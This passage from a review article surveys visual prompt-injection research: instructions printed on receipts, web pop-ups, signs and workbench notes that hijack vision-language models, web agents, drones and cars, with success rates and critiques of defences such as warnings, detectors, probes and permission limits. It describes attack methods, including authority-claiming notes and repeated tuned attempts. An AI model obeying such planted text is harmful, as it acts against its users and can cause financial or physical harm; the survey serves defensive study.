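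Part of this convergence follows from repetition alone. Suppose a typed instruction works 90% of the time, the same instruction in an image works 50% of the time, and attempts are independent. The gap on one attempt is 40 points. After eight attempts, the chance that at least one has worked is almost 100% for typed instructions and 1 − 0.5⁸, or 99.6%, for printed ones. The gap is now 0.4 points, although each printed attempt still works only 50% of the time.

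Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that ignores one version of a command is more likely to ignore the next. The example still explains how Qwen can follow a single printed command much less often than a typed one, even though an attacker who keeps trying succeeds almost as often with images as with text. The gap does offer real protection when the attacker gets only one attempt.

### Why the rates disagree

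Results for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 varied widely between these studies. Neither model obeyed any printed instruction in DirectInject. In the pooled banking test, GPT-5.5 obeyed in 16.7% of cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 11.9%. In Chen's search, both made the attacker's exact tool call in 47% of cases.

The number of attempts explains most of the gap between DirectInject and Chen's search, since Chen's method reached only 6% and 4% on these models with a single attempt. It explains less of the difference between Chen's results and those of the banking test, where attackers also had many attempts. In the banking test, only the human testers, not the automated methods, practised on GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. The human testers wrote attacks that could serve several goals, while Chen's search tuned a line for each task. The banking attacks also arrived in tool outputs, and models may be less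 likely to follow instructions there than in an image in the user's own message. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so we don't know how much each contributes.

The number of attempts can't explain the differences between models in the same test. The researchers ran the automated methods' practice attempts on both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and replayed the same pool of attacks on both, yet the success rate for image attacks was 9.5% on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 97.8% on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

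The medical results seem to suggest the opposite, since one fixed instruction misled GPT-4o most of the time, while Chen's reproduction of the earlier method succeeded at most 18% of the time on commercial models. But the models are two years apart, and Chen's attacker had a much harder goal. A model asked for a general description has to write only one false sentence to miss a cancer, whereas Chen's attacker needed an exact tool call from a model that was answering an unrelated question.

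These results also don't establish that images are more dangerous than text. Chen's main test had no typed version of the same attacks, so its high rates can't show how images compare with text. The pooled banking test did include typed versions, and no model had a higher rate with images than with text.

### Which documents researchers have tested

None of these injection tests used photographed receipts. *From Recognition to Reasoning* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 10,000 human-annotated receipts that could supply material for one. Its tasks cover reading the text, putting it in a standard format, inferring details that the receipt doesn't state, and extracting individual purchases. A tester could plant instructions in such receipts and check whether the model follows them and whether it still gets the total right.

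The closest evidence for invoices is the banking test by Zhang and colleagues, but its images were clean pages that software had drawn from text. Chen's document images are the closest match for forms, but a program had added the attacker's line. A line on the paper itself would share the creases, shadows and blur of the rest of the page. Researchers have tested medical images more directly, although the cancer study has only three cases of each type and the surgical study is about video.

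None of these studies tested identity badges, though such a test may exist elsewhere. The results for documents might not carry over to badges, because a badge in a photograph of a person takes up little of the picture, and even Chen's tuned lines rarely worked in very small type on GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. A close-up scan at a reception desk would remove that obstacle by making the badge's print as easy to read as a line on a form.

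## Trials with agents that act on screens, signs and labels

An agent is a model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as clicks, tool calls or driving commands. If a chat model answers "marigold" when a user asks for the total on a café receipt, the user can see the mistake and ask again. An agent that files expenses might submit a claim from the same receipt before anyone checks it. A planted instruction to claim a larger amount could then cost the company money, with no odd reply to reveal the problem.

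Screen agents usually take a new screenshot after each step, so they also see the same text repeatedly, and an agent that ignores a planted line at first may still follow it later. But most harmful goals take several steps, and the agent has to get all of them right. Suppose two agents are equally willing to follow planted instructions, but the less skilled one gets each step right 80% of the time and the more skilled one 98%. If an attack needs ten steps, the first agent will finish about 11% of the attacks it starts and the second about 82%.

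A trial with agents should record separately whether the agent noticed the text, attempted the action and completed it. A low completion rate could mean that agents resisted the instruction or that they tried to follow it and failed, and the attempt rate helps to distinguish the two.

### Attacks begun and attacks completed

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on working copies of Reddit and GitLab, a site where programmers share code. The attacker could only post an issue or a comment, as any user can. The 21 attacker goals included deleting the user's project and changing their email address. Each goal was combined with two user tasks and two ways of delivering the instruction, which made 84 cases. A language model judged whether the agent had turned away from the user's task, and a program checked whether the site ended up in the state the attacker wanted.

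| Model | Input | Attack begun | Attack completed | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Text | 34.5% | 2.4% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4o | Text | 32.1% | 1.2% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o | Text and screenshot | 42.9% | 3.6% | 69.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | Text | 85.7% | 16.7% | 70.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Screenshot | 58.3% | 6.0% | 56.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Screenshot | 53.6% | 3.6% | 60.7% |

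(These runs had no added defensive prompt. For o1, the table gives the more vulnerable of two set-ups.)

Only the two Claude agents worked from images alone. They began more than half of the attacks, but one completed only five of the 84 and the other three. Evtimov and colleagues call this "security through incompetence". Their evidence for this is fairly strong, because the Sonnet 3.5 agent also completed only 2% of a separate set of harder tasks that involved no attacker.

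Part of the gap also came from what the agents could see. Half of the cases put the whole instruction in the post, and the other half put part of it in a link's address. Sonnet 3.7 began 81.0% of the link attacks and completed none, whereas it began 26.2% of the attacks written entirely in the post and completed 7.1%. The researchers suggest that a screenshot may cut off a long address, so the agent clicks the link without seeing the next step. When the whole instruction is in the post, the agent sees the harmful goal immediately and has a reason to ignore the instruction.

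Later work doesn't always distinguish between attacks begun and attacks completed. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026), in its review of earlier research, gives WASP's attack success rates as 16% to 86%, which is the range for attacks begun across all of WASP's set-ups. The range for attacks completed was 0% to 17%.

### Pop-ups, chat messages and emails

*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) contains 306 test cases built on imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, a chat service and an email inbox. The planted instruction appeared in a pop-up on the first three sites and in a message on the other two. It directed the agent to take an action such as uploading a private file, deleting a file or messaging a stranger. Some agents could control a whole computer, and others only a browser. Three language models judged each run by majority vote, and they agreed with human labels on 98% of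 attempts and 95% of completions.

Each cell below gives the attempted rate followed by the completed rate, averaged over three runs.

| Agent | Amazon | Booking | BBC | Chat | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer, Sonnet 3.5 | 5.6% / 4.4% | 17.8% / 12.2% | 1.1% / 0.0% | 53.9% / 51.3% | 46.2% / 44.9% |
| Computer, Sonnet 3.7 | 47.8% / 31.7% | 59.4% / 36.7% | 19.4% / 16.7% | 59.0% / 46.2% | 38.5% / 37.2% |
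| Browser, Sonnet 3.7 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 98.3% | 100% / 96.5% | 23.3% / 16.7% | 41.7% / 36.7% |
| Browser, GPT-5 | 100% / 96.5% | 100% / 84.2% | 100% / 96.5% | 80.0% / 76.7% | 56.7% / 50.0% |
| Browser, GPT-4o | 100% / 87.7% | 100% / 84.2% | 94.7% / 49.1% | 66.7% / 60.0% | 45.0% / 40.0% |
| Browser, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% / 96.5% | 100% / 84.2% | 94.7% / 84.2% | 86.7% / 73.3% | 56.7% / 46.7% |
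| Browser, Llama 4 Maverick | 100% / 73.7% | 98.3% / 86.0% | 100% / 87.7% | 63.3% / 53.3% | 50.0% / 30.0% |
| Browser, DeepSeek-V3 | 100% / 79.0% | 100% / 75.4% | 100% / 82.5% | 80.0% / 70.0% | 56.7% / 41.7% |

These agents completed most of the attacks they attempted, unlike the agents in WASP. The tasks and software differ too much to attribute the higher completion rate to better models alone, but the results show that agents' lack of skill was not a dependable safeguard even in 2025.

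The rates for browser agents are weak evidence about images because the planted text was also in the page's code, which these agents can read. DeepSeek-V3 accepts only text, so its 100% rate on three sites can't have come from looking at the screen. The results for computer agents, which work from screenshots, are better evidence about printed instructions.

Cao and colleagues attribute the computer agents' lower rates to defences that Anthropic built into the models and the surrounding software. The chat results don't fit this well, since Sonnet 3.7 attempted 59.0% of the chat attacks as a computer agent and only 23.3% as a browser agent. The two kinds of agent also faced different test cases. The chat figures are imprecise because, judging by the published percentages, they come from only 13 cases for computer agents and 10 for browser agents.

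The user's task strongly affected how often the agent attempted an attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted 96.67% of the email attacks when asked to reply to emails and 16.67% when asked to summarize them. The 56.7% in the table is the average of the two. An instruction to send something is less out of place when the agent is already writing messages, so an agent that passes a test on summaries could still be unsafe for replying to emails.

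The study also counted how often the computer agents recognised an attack and declined to act. Sonnet 3.5 did so in 64.4% of the Booking cases, compared with 16.7% for Sonnet 3.7, and both were below 16% on email. A language model classified the responses from the agents' logs, so these figures don't show that the agents warned their users.

Attacks shown in later screenshots still worked. Sonnet 3.5 followed the planted message more often when it appeared late in the task, while Sonnet 3.7 followed it more often when it appeared early. There were so few cases that this difference could be due to chance.

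All of these scores are out of date, since GPT-5, the newest model in either benchmark, came out in August 2025. In the 2026 results described earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 agents were vulnerable to persistent attackers in a graphical interface, while Opus 5 agents were much more resistant.

The informal website-screenshot tests described earlier are weaker evidence about agents, because the models only named the number beside a login button without clicking it. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose a decoy more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet but as often as Claude 4 Sonnet, so the tests don't show a consistent difference between Google's and Anthropic's models.

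### Signs shown to drones and cars

In a physical scene, an attacker needs only a sheet of paper placed where the camera will see it. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested signs on systems in which a vision-language model chooses what a drone or car should do. An automated search picked each sign's wording and colours using one set of images, and the researchers then tested the sign on different images. For the last two rows of the table, they printed the signs and photographed them with the camera of a small robotic car.

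| Task | Images | GPT-4o, no sign → sign | InternVL2.5-8B, no sign → sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a roof for an emergency landing | Simulated | 0.0% → 71.4% | 21.9% → 52.2% |
| Find a particular police car | Simulated | 0.0% → 91.0% | 15.0% → 66.5% |
| Choose a driving action | Driving dataset, sign added by software | 2.1% → 81.9% | 33.1% → 51.3% |
| Stop for an obstacle, sign on the obstacle | Real camera | 4.3% → 87.8% | 17.4% → 54.3% |
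| Stop for an obstacle, sign beside it | Real camera | 4.3% → 92.5% | 17.4% → 42.1% |

Each figure is the share of images for which the model gave the answer the attacker wanted. InternVL often gave that answer even without a sign, so the signs raised its rate in the driving task by only 18 points, to 51.3%.

Only the driving signs gave the system instructions. In the police car test, the attacker put a false police marking on a civilian car. That is a misleading label, like the note on CLIP's apple, so the 91.0% result isn't evidence that the model follows printed instructions. The landing sign is a borderline case because it falsely stated that a roof was safe.

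Burbano and colleagues count an attack on the robotic car as successful if it makes the car drive into the obstacle, but the success rates appear to come from the model's commands on photographs taken in various positions and lighting. Their control removed the sign. A sign with neutral words would have been a better comparison, since it would show whether any sheet of paper on the obstacle affects the model's commands.

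GPT-4o's explanations make it unlikely that the sign merely distracted it, though. In one, it identified the obstacle and noted that moving forward could cause a collision, but still told the car to proceed because the sign suggested this was safe.

One experiment used a flight simulator to follow a drone's decision through to landing. The drone always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign. When there was a sign on the other, debris-covered roof, the drone landed there in 92% of runs, even though the view kept changing during the approach.

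### Distance, angle and lighting

Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, assumed an attacker who doesn't know what the user will ask and can't experiment on the system. They printed orders on everyday objects, such as paper bags and posters, and addressed the model by its assigned name. They tested ten models with over 100 user requests in simulated streets and buildings, and the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in most combinations of model and task. The clearest exception was Claude 3.5 Haiku, at 16% to 35%.

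They then tested six models on a real vehicle that sent camera images to a server for navigation decisions. Results for four of the models show how the conditions affected the outcome.

| Condition | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini Pro 002 | Llama 3.2 90B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 metre away | 93% | 99% | 96% | 81% |
| 3 metres away | 82% | 89% | 85% | 50% |
| 5 metres away | 36% | 28% | 31% | 5% |
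| Viewed from 20° | 90% | 97% | 99% | 67% |
| Viewed from 45° | 69% | 70% | 71% | 53% |
| Viewed from 60° | 12% | 31% | 9% | 3% |
| Daylight | 98% | 100% | 98% | 61% |
| Night | 95% | 97% | 91% | 55% |
| Heavy motion blur | 30% | 39% | 55% | 25% |

Darkness had little effect on the attack, but distance, blur and steep angles had a large one. The attack was robust at viewing angles up to 20° but clearly not at 60°, although Ling and colleagues describe it as highly robust to viewing angle. The simulators overstated its success against GPT-4o at 60°, with rates of 61% and 76% compared with 12% on the real vehicle.

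The low rates at 5 metres offer little protection to a vehicle that is driving towards the sign. Llama's rates at 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 metres were 5%, 36%, 50%, 67% and 81%. If each view were an independent chance, the sign would work at least once on the approach with probability

$$1 - 0.95 \times 0.64 \times 0.50 \times 0.33 \times 0.19 \approx 98\%.$$

Views of the same sign tend to succeed or fail together, so the true figure is probably between 81% and 98%. Whether one success matters depends on the action. A vehicle can recover from a needless stop but may not recover from a wrong turn into traffic.

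These rates may overstate the attack's effect, because an attack counted as successful if the attacker's target word appeared anywhere in the output. One example target, "stop", is also among the vehicle's ordinary commands, so some successes could be stops that the model would have ordered anyway. The paper gives neither a rate for the same scenes without the printed order nor the number of trials behind each rate.

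### Notes on a robot's workbench

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, used much better controls. They photographed a real workbench with toy fruit and vegetables, three coloured baskets and a printed note. The operator's command always required the model to put a fruit in the blue basket. They tested three models on 20 attack notes and one harmless greeting, in three layouts and with three versions of the command. They ran each combination ten times, for a total of 5,670 trials. The models returned plans naming an item and a basket, but no robot carried them out.

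The 20 notes fell into four categories. Five looked like ordinary workplace labels, five stated a different sorting rule, five claimed to come from the system, the operator or a safety authority, and five directly contradicted the command. Each category rate below is an average over the three commands, based on 450 trials.

| Type of note | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
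| Ordinary label | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Different sorting rule | 6.7% | 12.7% | 2.0% |
| Claimed authority | 72.2% | 70.0% | 10.7% |
| Direct contradiction | 29.1% | 34.9% | 7.3% |
| All attack notes | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Harmless greeting | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The greeting never changed the plan in the attacker's favour, so the effects of the other notes must come from their content. Notes that claimed authority worked far better than any others on GPT-4o and Gemini. Notes with a different sorting rule worked only when the operator had also stated a rule, which suggests that a more detailed command can give an attacker something to rewrite.

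The models' explanations mentioned the note in 99.9% of the 1,105 successful attacks, so the models had noticed the text and followed it anyway. When Qwen's explanation mentioned the note, it complied only about 21% of the time. It obeyed in 90 of these trials and rejected the note in about 345, which were 20.2% of the failed attacks on it. The same calculation gives compliance rates of about 58% for Gemini and 77% for GPT-4o. These figures contradict Samarakoon and colleagues' claim that Qwen always complied when it mentioned a note. They also argue that Qwen resisted mainly because it paid less attention to text, but Qwen seems to have been better at rejecting notes as well as less likely to mention them. This comparison is limited because a keyword search identified the mentions, and a short explanation may omit something the model saw.

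One note falsely claimed that the correct basket was out of service, and it succeeded in 89% of trials with GPT-4o, 82% with Gemini and 3% with Qwen. A human worker who found such a note would probably ask the supervisor about it. That may be the best response, but the models could not ask because the required format made them name one of the three baskets.

In these trials, the web agents ran in closed copies of sites or with invented data, the drone flew in a simulator, and the vehicles belonged to the researchers. The results show that text in an image can change a model's decision, but they can't establish whether such text has injured anyone or cost anyone money outside a test.

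### When a sign should be obeyed

Ignoring every instruction in the picture would have stopped most of these attacks, but it would also make a car drive past stop signs. Burbano and colleagues point to videos of autonomous vehicles struggling with flaggers, the workers who direct traffic around roadworks with handheld signs. A robot arm similarly has to heed shelf labels, warnings on packaging and the directions on medicine.

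Under the instruction hierarchy, a passenger who asks a car to drive to the station has presumably delegated some authority to traffic signs, but not to a poster in a shop window. The model has to judge who put up a sign from its appearance, which an attacker can copy. Requiring signs to prove their origin could work in a household or warehouse with a known set of people. Burbano and colleagues argue that this fails on public streets and in disaster zones, where a legitimate instruction may come from a stranger with a cardboard sign.

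They propose that the system should instead judge whether an instruction is appropriate given the surroundings and the mission. That would help with several of the attacks above, because an order to drive on conflicts with an obstacle ahead, and a claim that a roof is safe conflicts with visible debris. It would help much less with a false detour or a note that a basket is out of service, because nothing else in the picture contradicts them.

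The harm a mistake would do is a useful guide in those cases. Obeying a false request to slow down usually does less harm than ignoring a real one, while an order to go ahead despite a visible danger deserves much more suspicion. This isn't a complete rule, since a false order to stop could strand a car on a motorway or keep a delivery robot from ever arriving.

The three studies of physical scenes mainly measured how often models followed the attacker's text. To find out whether a model can tell genuine signs from an attacker's, a tester would also have to show it real stop signs, real roadworks and accurate out-of-service notices, and count how often it wrongly ignored them. Both counts are needed because a model that resists attacks may also ignore useful text. In the overlaid-text tests described earlier, GPT-5 resisted every misleading instruction but also ignored nearly all the helpful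 ones.

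## Trials of countermeasures

A countermeasure can fail by letting an attack through or by stopping the model from using printed text that the user needs. On the café receipt, it might let the model obey the "marigold" line, make it refuse to read out the total, or flag a harmless line such as "keep this receipt for returns". Most trials measure only how many attacks get through, so a countermeasure's side effects are often less certain than its benefits.

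### Warnings in the prompt

The easiest countermeasure is to add a sentence or two to the system prompt about what the model should distrust or withhold. Wang and colleagues tested a protective system prompt on the images of personal data in VisualLeakBench. The table shows how often each model disclosed the data with and without this prompt.

| Model | 500 synthetic notes | 24 or 25 real screenshots |
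|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38.2% → 0.0% | 24% → 0% |
| Grok-4 | 20.4% → 0.0% | 16% → 0% |
| Claude 4 | 74.4% → 2.2% | 44% → 0% |
| Gemini-3 Flash | 60.6% → 60.6% | 50% → 0% |

With so few screenshots, the zeros in the last column are compatible with true rates of up to about 13%. Gemini's result on the synthetic notes is odd, because the same prompt cut its disclosures from typed text from 89.6% to zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that the prompt fails on this particular style of sticky note. But the exact tie between the results with and without the prompt could also have occurred because the software failed to send the system prompt, so the result needs repeating.

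The notes contained no planted instructions, so this test provides little evidence about those. A disclosure rate of zero also means that the model would turn away people who honestly need help reading their own notes, a drawback the test does not measure.

Cheng and colleagues tested whether models would comply less with printed instructions if the user's question began with a request to ignore text in the image. When the printed instruction was to reply "sorry", the request reduced GPT-4o's compliance from 60.0% to 12.0% and Qwen2.5-VL-72B's from 90.3% to 41.9%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's only from 66.5% to 50.0%. These models are old, and the users' questions were about objects in photographs, so the models could answer without reading any text. A model that took the same request literally couldn't read the total on a receipt.

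Chen and colleagues tried two more precise warnings on newer models. In one, they told the model to treat all text in images as data. In the other, they told it to call a tool only if the user requested the call in the current message. They also tested five other simple defences. They ran all of these tests on images that their search had tuned to trigger a tool call in the undefended model.

| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
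|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Warning: image text is data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Warning: only tools the user asks for | 46% | 8% | 18% |
| Heavy JPEG compression | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Halve the resolution, then enlarge | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| Add a filtered transcript | 38% | 19% | 46% |
| Add a filtered transcript and a warning | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| Add an unfiltered transcript between warnings | 21% | 6% | 5% |

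Both warnings worked much better on Claude and Gemini than on GPT-5.5. Degrading the image worked best on GPT-5.5, but it would also make small print on a receipt harder to read. Chen and colleagues give no figures for how well the defended models answered the user's questions.

Some of the drops may be due to chance, because the search stopped as soon as an image worked, and a few images might have failed on a second try even without a defence. For GPT-5.5 this can't matter much, because its rate was still 46% under the second warning.

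The main objection to all seven defences is that Chen and colleagues didn't let the attacker revise the images after they added the defences. In their OpenClaw simulation, persistent attackers easily got past the written warnings. A warning is still worth including against someone who gets only one attempt, such as a customer who submits a single receipt, because it is so easy to add.

### Training and the developers' own figures

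Developers also train models to follow the instruction hierarchy. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, the 2024 paper behind this approach, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 to answer as if it had never seen a lower-ranked instruction that conflicts with a higher-ranked one. They also trained it to follow lower-ranked instructions that fit the user's request. Without that training, a model could learn to ignore the printed directions on a form the user wants filled in.

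GPT-3.5 takes only text, so the experiment couldn't show whether the lesson also applies to images. Rules for handling conflicting instructions have to cover images too. In the first Model Spec, OpenAI (2024) ranked conflicting instructions by the role of the message containing them, such as developer, user or tool. But the user role was also a catch-all for data supplied to the model, so the role alone can't distinguish a user's question from a receipt attached to it. The October 2025 version addresses this by giving images no authority by default.

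Those rules set out how models should behave, but the main source on how the newest models actually behave is their developers' own tests. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, a document on the model's safety tests, Anthropic reports that in its tests of agents, the model improved most over Opus 4.8 at resisting prompt injection, across coding, computer use and browser use.

Anthropic tested some earlier models in its browser extension, with and without the extension's safeguards, using an automated attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. Without safeguards, 8.0% of the attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded. The original safeguards lowered this to 7.6%, and improved ones to 1.4%. For Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 13.8%, 10.8% and 1.9%. The improved safeguards made a bigger difference than the choice between these two models. The percentages are shares of the attacks that the model encountered,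 so 1.4% isn't the chance that an attacker with 100 attempts succeeds at least once.

Other developers publish less than Anthropic about their injection tests. VentureBeat compared the documents available after Opus 4.8 was released in May 2026 and found that Anthropic reported tests for four settings (tool use, coding, computer use and browsing). OpenAI reported a single score for GPT-5.5, which covered known attacks on connectors (links between the model and outside services). Google published no injection results for Gemini 3.x.

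Developers' private tests of their own models warrant some caution, though outside tests by Zhang's and Chen's teams also found large differences between models. The more practical problem is that results grouped by setting don't isolate instructions printed in an image, so a company that processes receipts would still need to test the model on receipts.

### Screening the image before the model acts

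Another option is to check images before the model processes them, and block any that seem to contain an attack or send them to a person. The simplest version runs an OCR program and searches the transcript for phrases typical of injections. *MPIDetector* (Li and Li, 2026) used such a keyword filter as a baseline, and it caught 88.3% of 2,000 attack images, most of them from tests of web agents. An attacker can avoid the listed phrases by rewording the instruction. OCR filters can also miss text that the model reads, as the security firm DeepKeep reported in a case covered by IT-Online.

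In Chen's filtered defence, GPT-5-mini transcribed the page, leaving out any injections it found, and the main model then received both the transcript and the original image. The image still contained the injection, which helps explain why filtering alone left GPT-5.5 at 38%.

Chen and colleagues reduced compliance most consistently by placing the unfiltered transcript between two warnings. This is surprising because Liu and colleagues found that Qwen obeyed more often when an OCR transcript replaced the page. However, Chen and colleagues kept the image and marked the transcript as untrusted. An attacker who knew about the transcript might still tune the printed instruction to work as text.

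MPIDetector replaces the keyword search with a second vision-language model, prompted to act as a security researcher and given two harmless examples and two attacks. The model classifies each new image as benign, suspicious or malicious, and suspicious images count as attacks.

| Detector | Attack images caught | Harmless images flagged | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | 88.3% | 0 of 1,072 | – |
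| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 98.9% | 0 of 1,072 | 30 of 120 |
| Doubao-seed-1.6-flash | 96.9% | 0 of 1,072 | 0 of 120 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 86.3% | 0 of 1,072 | 30 of 120 |

The version with Qwen caught slightly fewer attacks than the keyword filter, so using a language model doesn't always improve detection. Doubao avoided false alarms on text but missed 29% of the text attacks.

The zero false-alarm rates on harmless images are much less reassuring than they look, because 1,000 of the 1,072 images were photographs of yoga poses. These have little or no writing, so they should be easy for a detector that looks for hostile writing. The other 72 images were harder, but zero false alarms in 72 is compatible with a true rate of about 5%. At that rate, if one receipt in a thousand had a planted line, a detector would raise about fifty false alarms for each planted line. On harmless text such as emails and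 comments, which is closer to what a receipt contains, two of the three detectors flagged a quarter of the samples.

Li and Li acknowledge that using a second model as a detector adds delay and computation. The detector also reads the same image, so an attacker could try to make it classify the image as safe. But the detector has no tools to misuse, and the attacker would need text that both passes the detector and controls the main model. The test used attacks from existing collections, so the results don't show how hard it would be to write such text.

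### False alarms on harmless documents

A detector learns whatever separates the attacks from the harmless cases in its training data, which may have little to do with the attack itself. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied this by testing linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal states, on six open models working as text agents. Probes need little extra compute because the model computes those states anyway. According to the paper, Anthropic runs injection probes on tool outputs in many of its products.

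Probes for detecting injections are usually trained to distinguish the moment just after an agent reads an injection from other moments in the same attacked runs. Those moments also differ in how far the conversation has got and how much text the agent has just read. The researchers built a classifier from seven measures of this kind, without using the model's states or the wording. In new applications, it still scored a random attack higher than a random harmless moment 91% to 96% of the time. A probe could therefore score very well on this test without detecting injections.

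They then tested the probes on three harder kinds of harmless case. A clean twin was the same moment in the same task without the injection. A look-alike presented a harmless notice in the formatting of an attack. The third kind was an ordinary instruction to a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. The table gives the median rates at the default threshold for applications the probes had seen in training.

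| Harmless case | Standard probe | Probe trained with matched cases |
|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 80% flagged | 17% flagged |
| Look-alike | 98% flagged | 11% flagged |
| Instruction to a person | 90% flagged | 33% flagged |

The researchers improved the probe by adding clean twins, look-alikes, other clean moments and unformatted attacks to its training data. The data did not include instructions to people, such as "sign here" or "return within 30 days", and the probe still flagged a third of them. Such lines are common on receipts and forms.

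False alarms are less harmful if a probe only decides which items get a slower second check. Kale and Vishwanath estimated the workload for a million tool outputs, 1% of them attacks. At the default threshold, the standard probe would send 315,000 outputs to the second check and the improved one 74,000. At a second per check, that is about 88 hours compared with 21. At least 64,000 of the improved probe's 74,000 would be false alarms, since only 10,000 outputs are attacks.

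A stricter threshold, set to flag 1% of normal traffic, reduced the number of checks. At that threshold, the improved probe caught 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 79% for the standard probe. Most of that gain came from a better classifier, which caught 91% when trained on the old data. In applications absent from the training data, the two probes caught nearly the same share of attacks (82% and 80%).

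The study used no images, so these rates don't apply to receipts, but its method would. A tester could photograph each receipt with the planted line, with a harmless line printed in the same type, and with neither, then count how many of each version the detector flags.

### Steering internal states

A defence can also change a model's internal states instead of only reading them. *ARGUS* (2025) identifies a "safety subspace", a set of directions in those states that control which instructions the model follows, and steers the states along them while the model runs. Ideally, this would make the model less likely to follow the "marigold" line without making it less likely to answer the user's question about the total.

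The approach needs access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a closed model can't add it. The paper also limits its work to one user instruction and one injected instruction. Chen and colleagues say its evaluation lacks a realistic user task, which matters because the hard part is suppressing one instruction while the model carries out another. A photographed form with twenty legitimate instructions and one injected instruction would be a much stronger test.

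### Turning untrusted text into an image

Models can read instructions in images but are less likely to obey them, and Zhang and colleagues use this modality gap as a defence. Their program, Pictionary, turns untrusted documents and tool outputs into images before the model reads them, but leaves the system prompt and the user's request as text. The developer doesn't have to retrain the model or decide which sentences are suspicious.

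Zhang and colleagues compared rendering with three existing defences on DirectInject, using GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K2.6. The best of the three, DataFilter, which rewrites documents to remove injections, lowered the attack success rate from 71–88% to 13–32%, but the models then answered the user's questions correctly in only 87% or 88% of cases. Rendering lowered the attack success rate to 3.6% for all three models and left accuracy at 99% or 100%. The team didn't tune the attacks to each defence. Rendering did less well in their tests with persistent attackers, where Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite still obeyed the injected instructions in 97.8% of banking cases.

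The loss in performance on the user's task depends on how exactly the model has to copy what it reads. The researchers measured success without attacks on τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service, and on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software faults. The arrows run from results with text to results with images.

| Model | τ²-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
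|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 87.2% → 85.9% | 65% → 65% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 44.5% → 43.6% | 66% → 56% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.4% → 48.3% | 66% → 57% |

To edit a program, a model has to quote the existing code exactly, and one misread character can make a correct fix fail. That probably explains the drops of 10 and 9 points, although with only 100 tasks, part of them could be due to chance. An account number on an invoice also has to be copied exactly. In AgentDojo, with attacks present, the effect on the user's task ranged from a loss of 14.4 points for Grok 4.3 to a gain of 9.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A gain is possible because an agent that ignores the attacker may be more likely to finish the user's task. Rendering also increases the cost, but never more than doubled it in the team's measurements.

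Rendering text as an image can't protect the café receipt, however, or any other document that arrives as an image, because the planted line is already in an image. If a company receives some invoices as emails and others as photographs, rendering can protect only the emails.

The modality gap could also shrink with future training. Zhang and colleagues present rendering as an addition to other defences. For instance, a developer could run a text filter on the email before rendering it.

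### Limits on what the agent may do

The measures described so far try to stop the model from obeying printed instructions. Permission limits restrict what it can do when it does obey. Ordinary software sits between the model and its tools and checks each action against fixed rules. An expense agent might be free to draft a claim but need a person's approval to pay more than a set amount or to use a new bank account. It might also have no email tool. Text on a receipt can't override these rules, because the software that enforces them never reads the receipt.

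The limits matter more as agents gain abilities. Anthropic points out that an attacker who influences a browser agent can exploit any of its abilities to visit addresses, fill in forms, click buttons and download files. Zhang and colleagues note that controls outside the model can offer stronger, sometimes provable, guarantees than the other defences, but take a lot of work to build and integrate.

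None of the trials with images measured attacks before and after adding such limits, so the argument for them depends on what the attacks needed to work. Chen's attack on OpenClaw had to overwrite a file that the assistant loads each time it starts. Software that required the owner's approval to change that file would have exposed the attack even though the model had obeyed. Similar gaps have affected real products that read text. Kale and Vishwanath describe how one crafted email made Microsoft 365 Copilot send internal data to an attacker without a click from the user. Requiring approval before sending internal data to outside addresses would have addressed that directly.

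People may approve requests without reading them, especially if the software asks many times a day. Developers can reduce this risk by asking for approval only when an action is costly or hard to reverse. The approval screen should show the exact action, taken from the tool call, because a hijacked agent could write a reassuring summary. In the follow-up to VisualLeakBench, the copied text usually appeared in the tool call but not in the reply. If the screen shows "Pay 146.00" next to a photograph of a receipt for 14.60, a tired reviewer has a fair chance of noticing the mismatch.

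A limit on payments caps the loss but does not prevent it, since a planted line could still raise the claim to 49. The limit also does not protect the model's answer, because a model needs no permission to reply "marigold" or to report that a scan shows a healthy organ. Someone who relies on the answer still has to check it against the picture.
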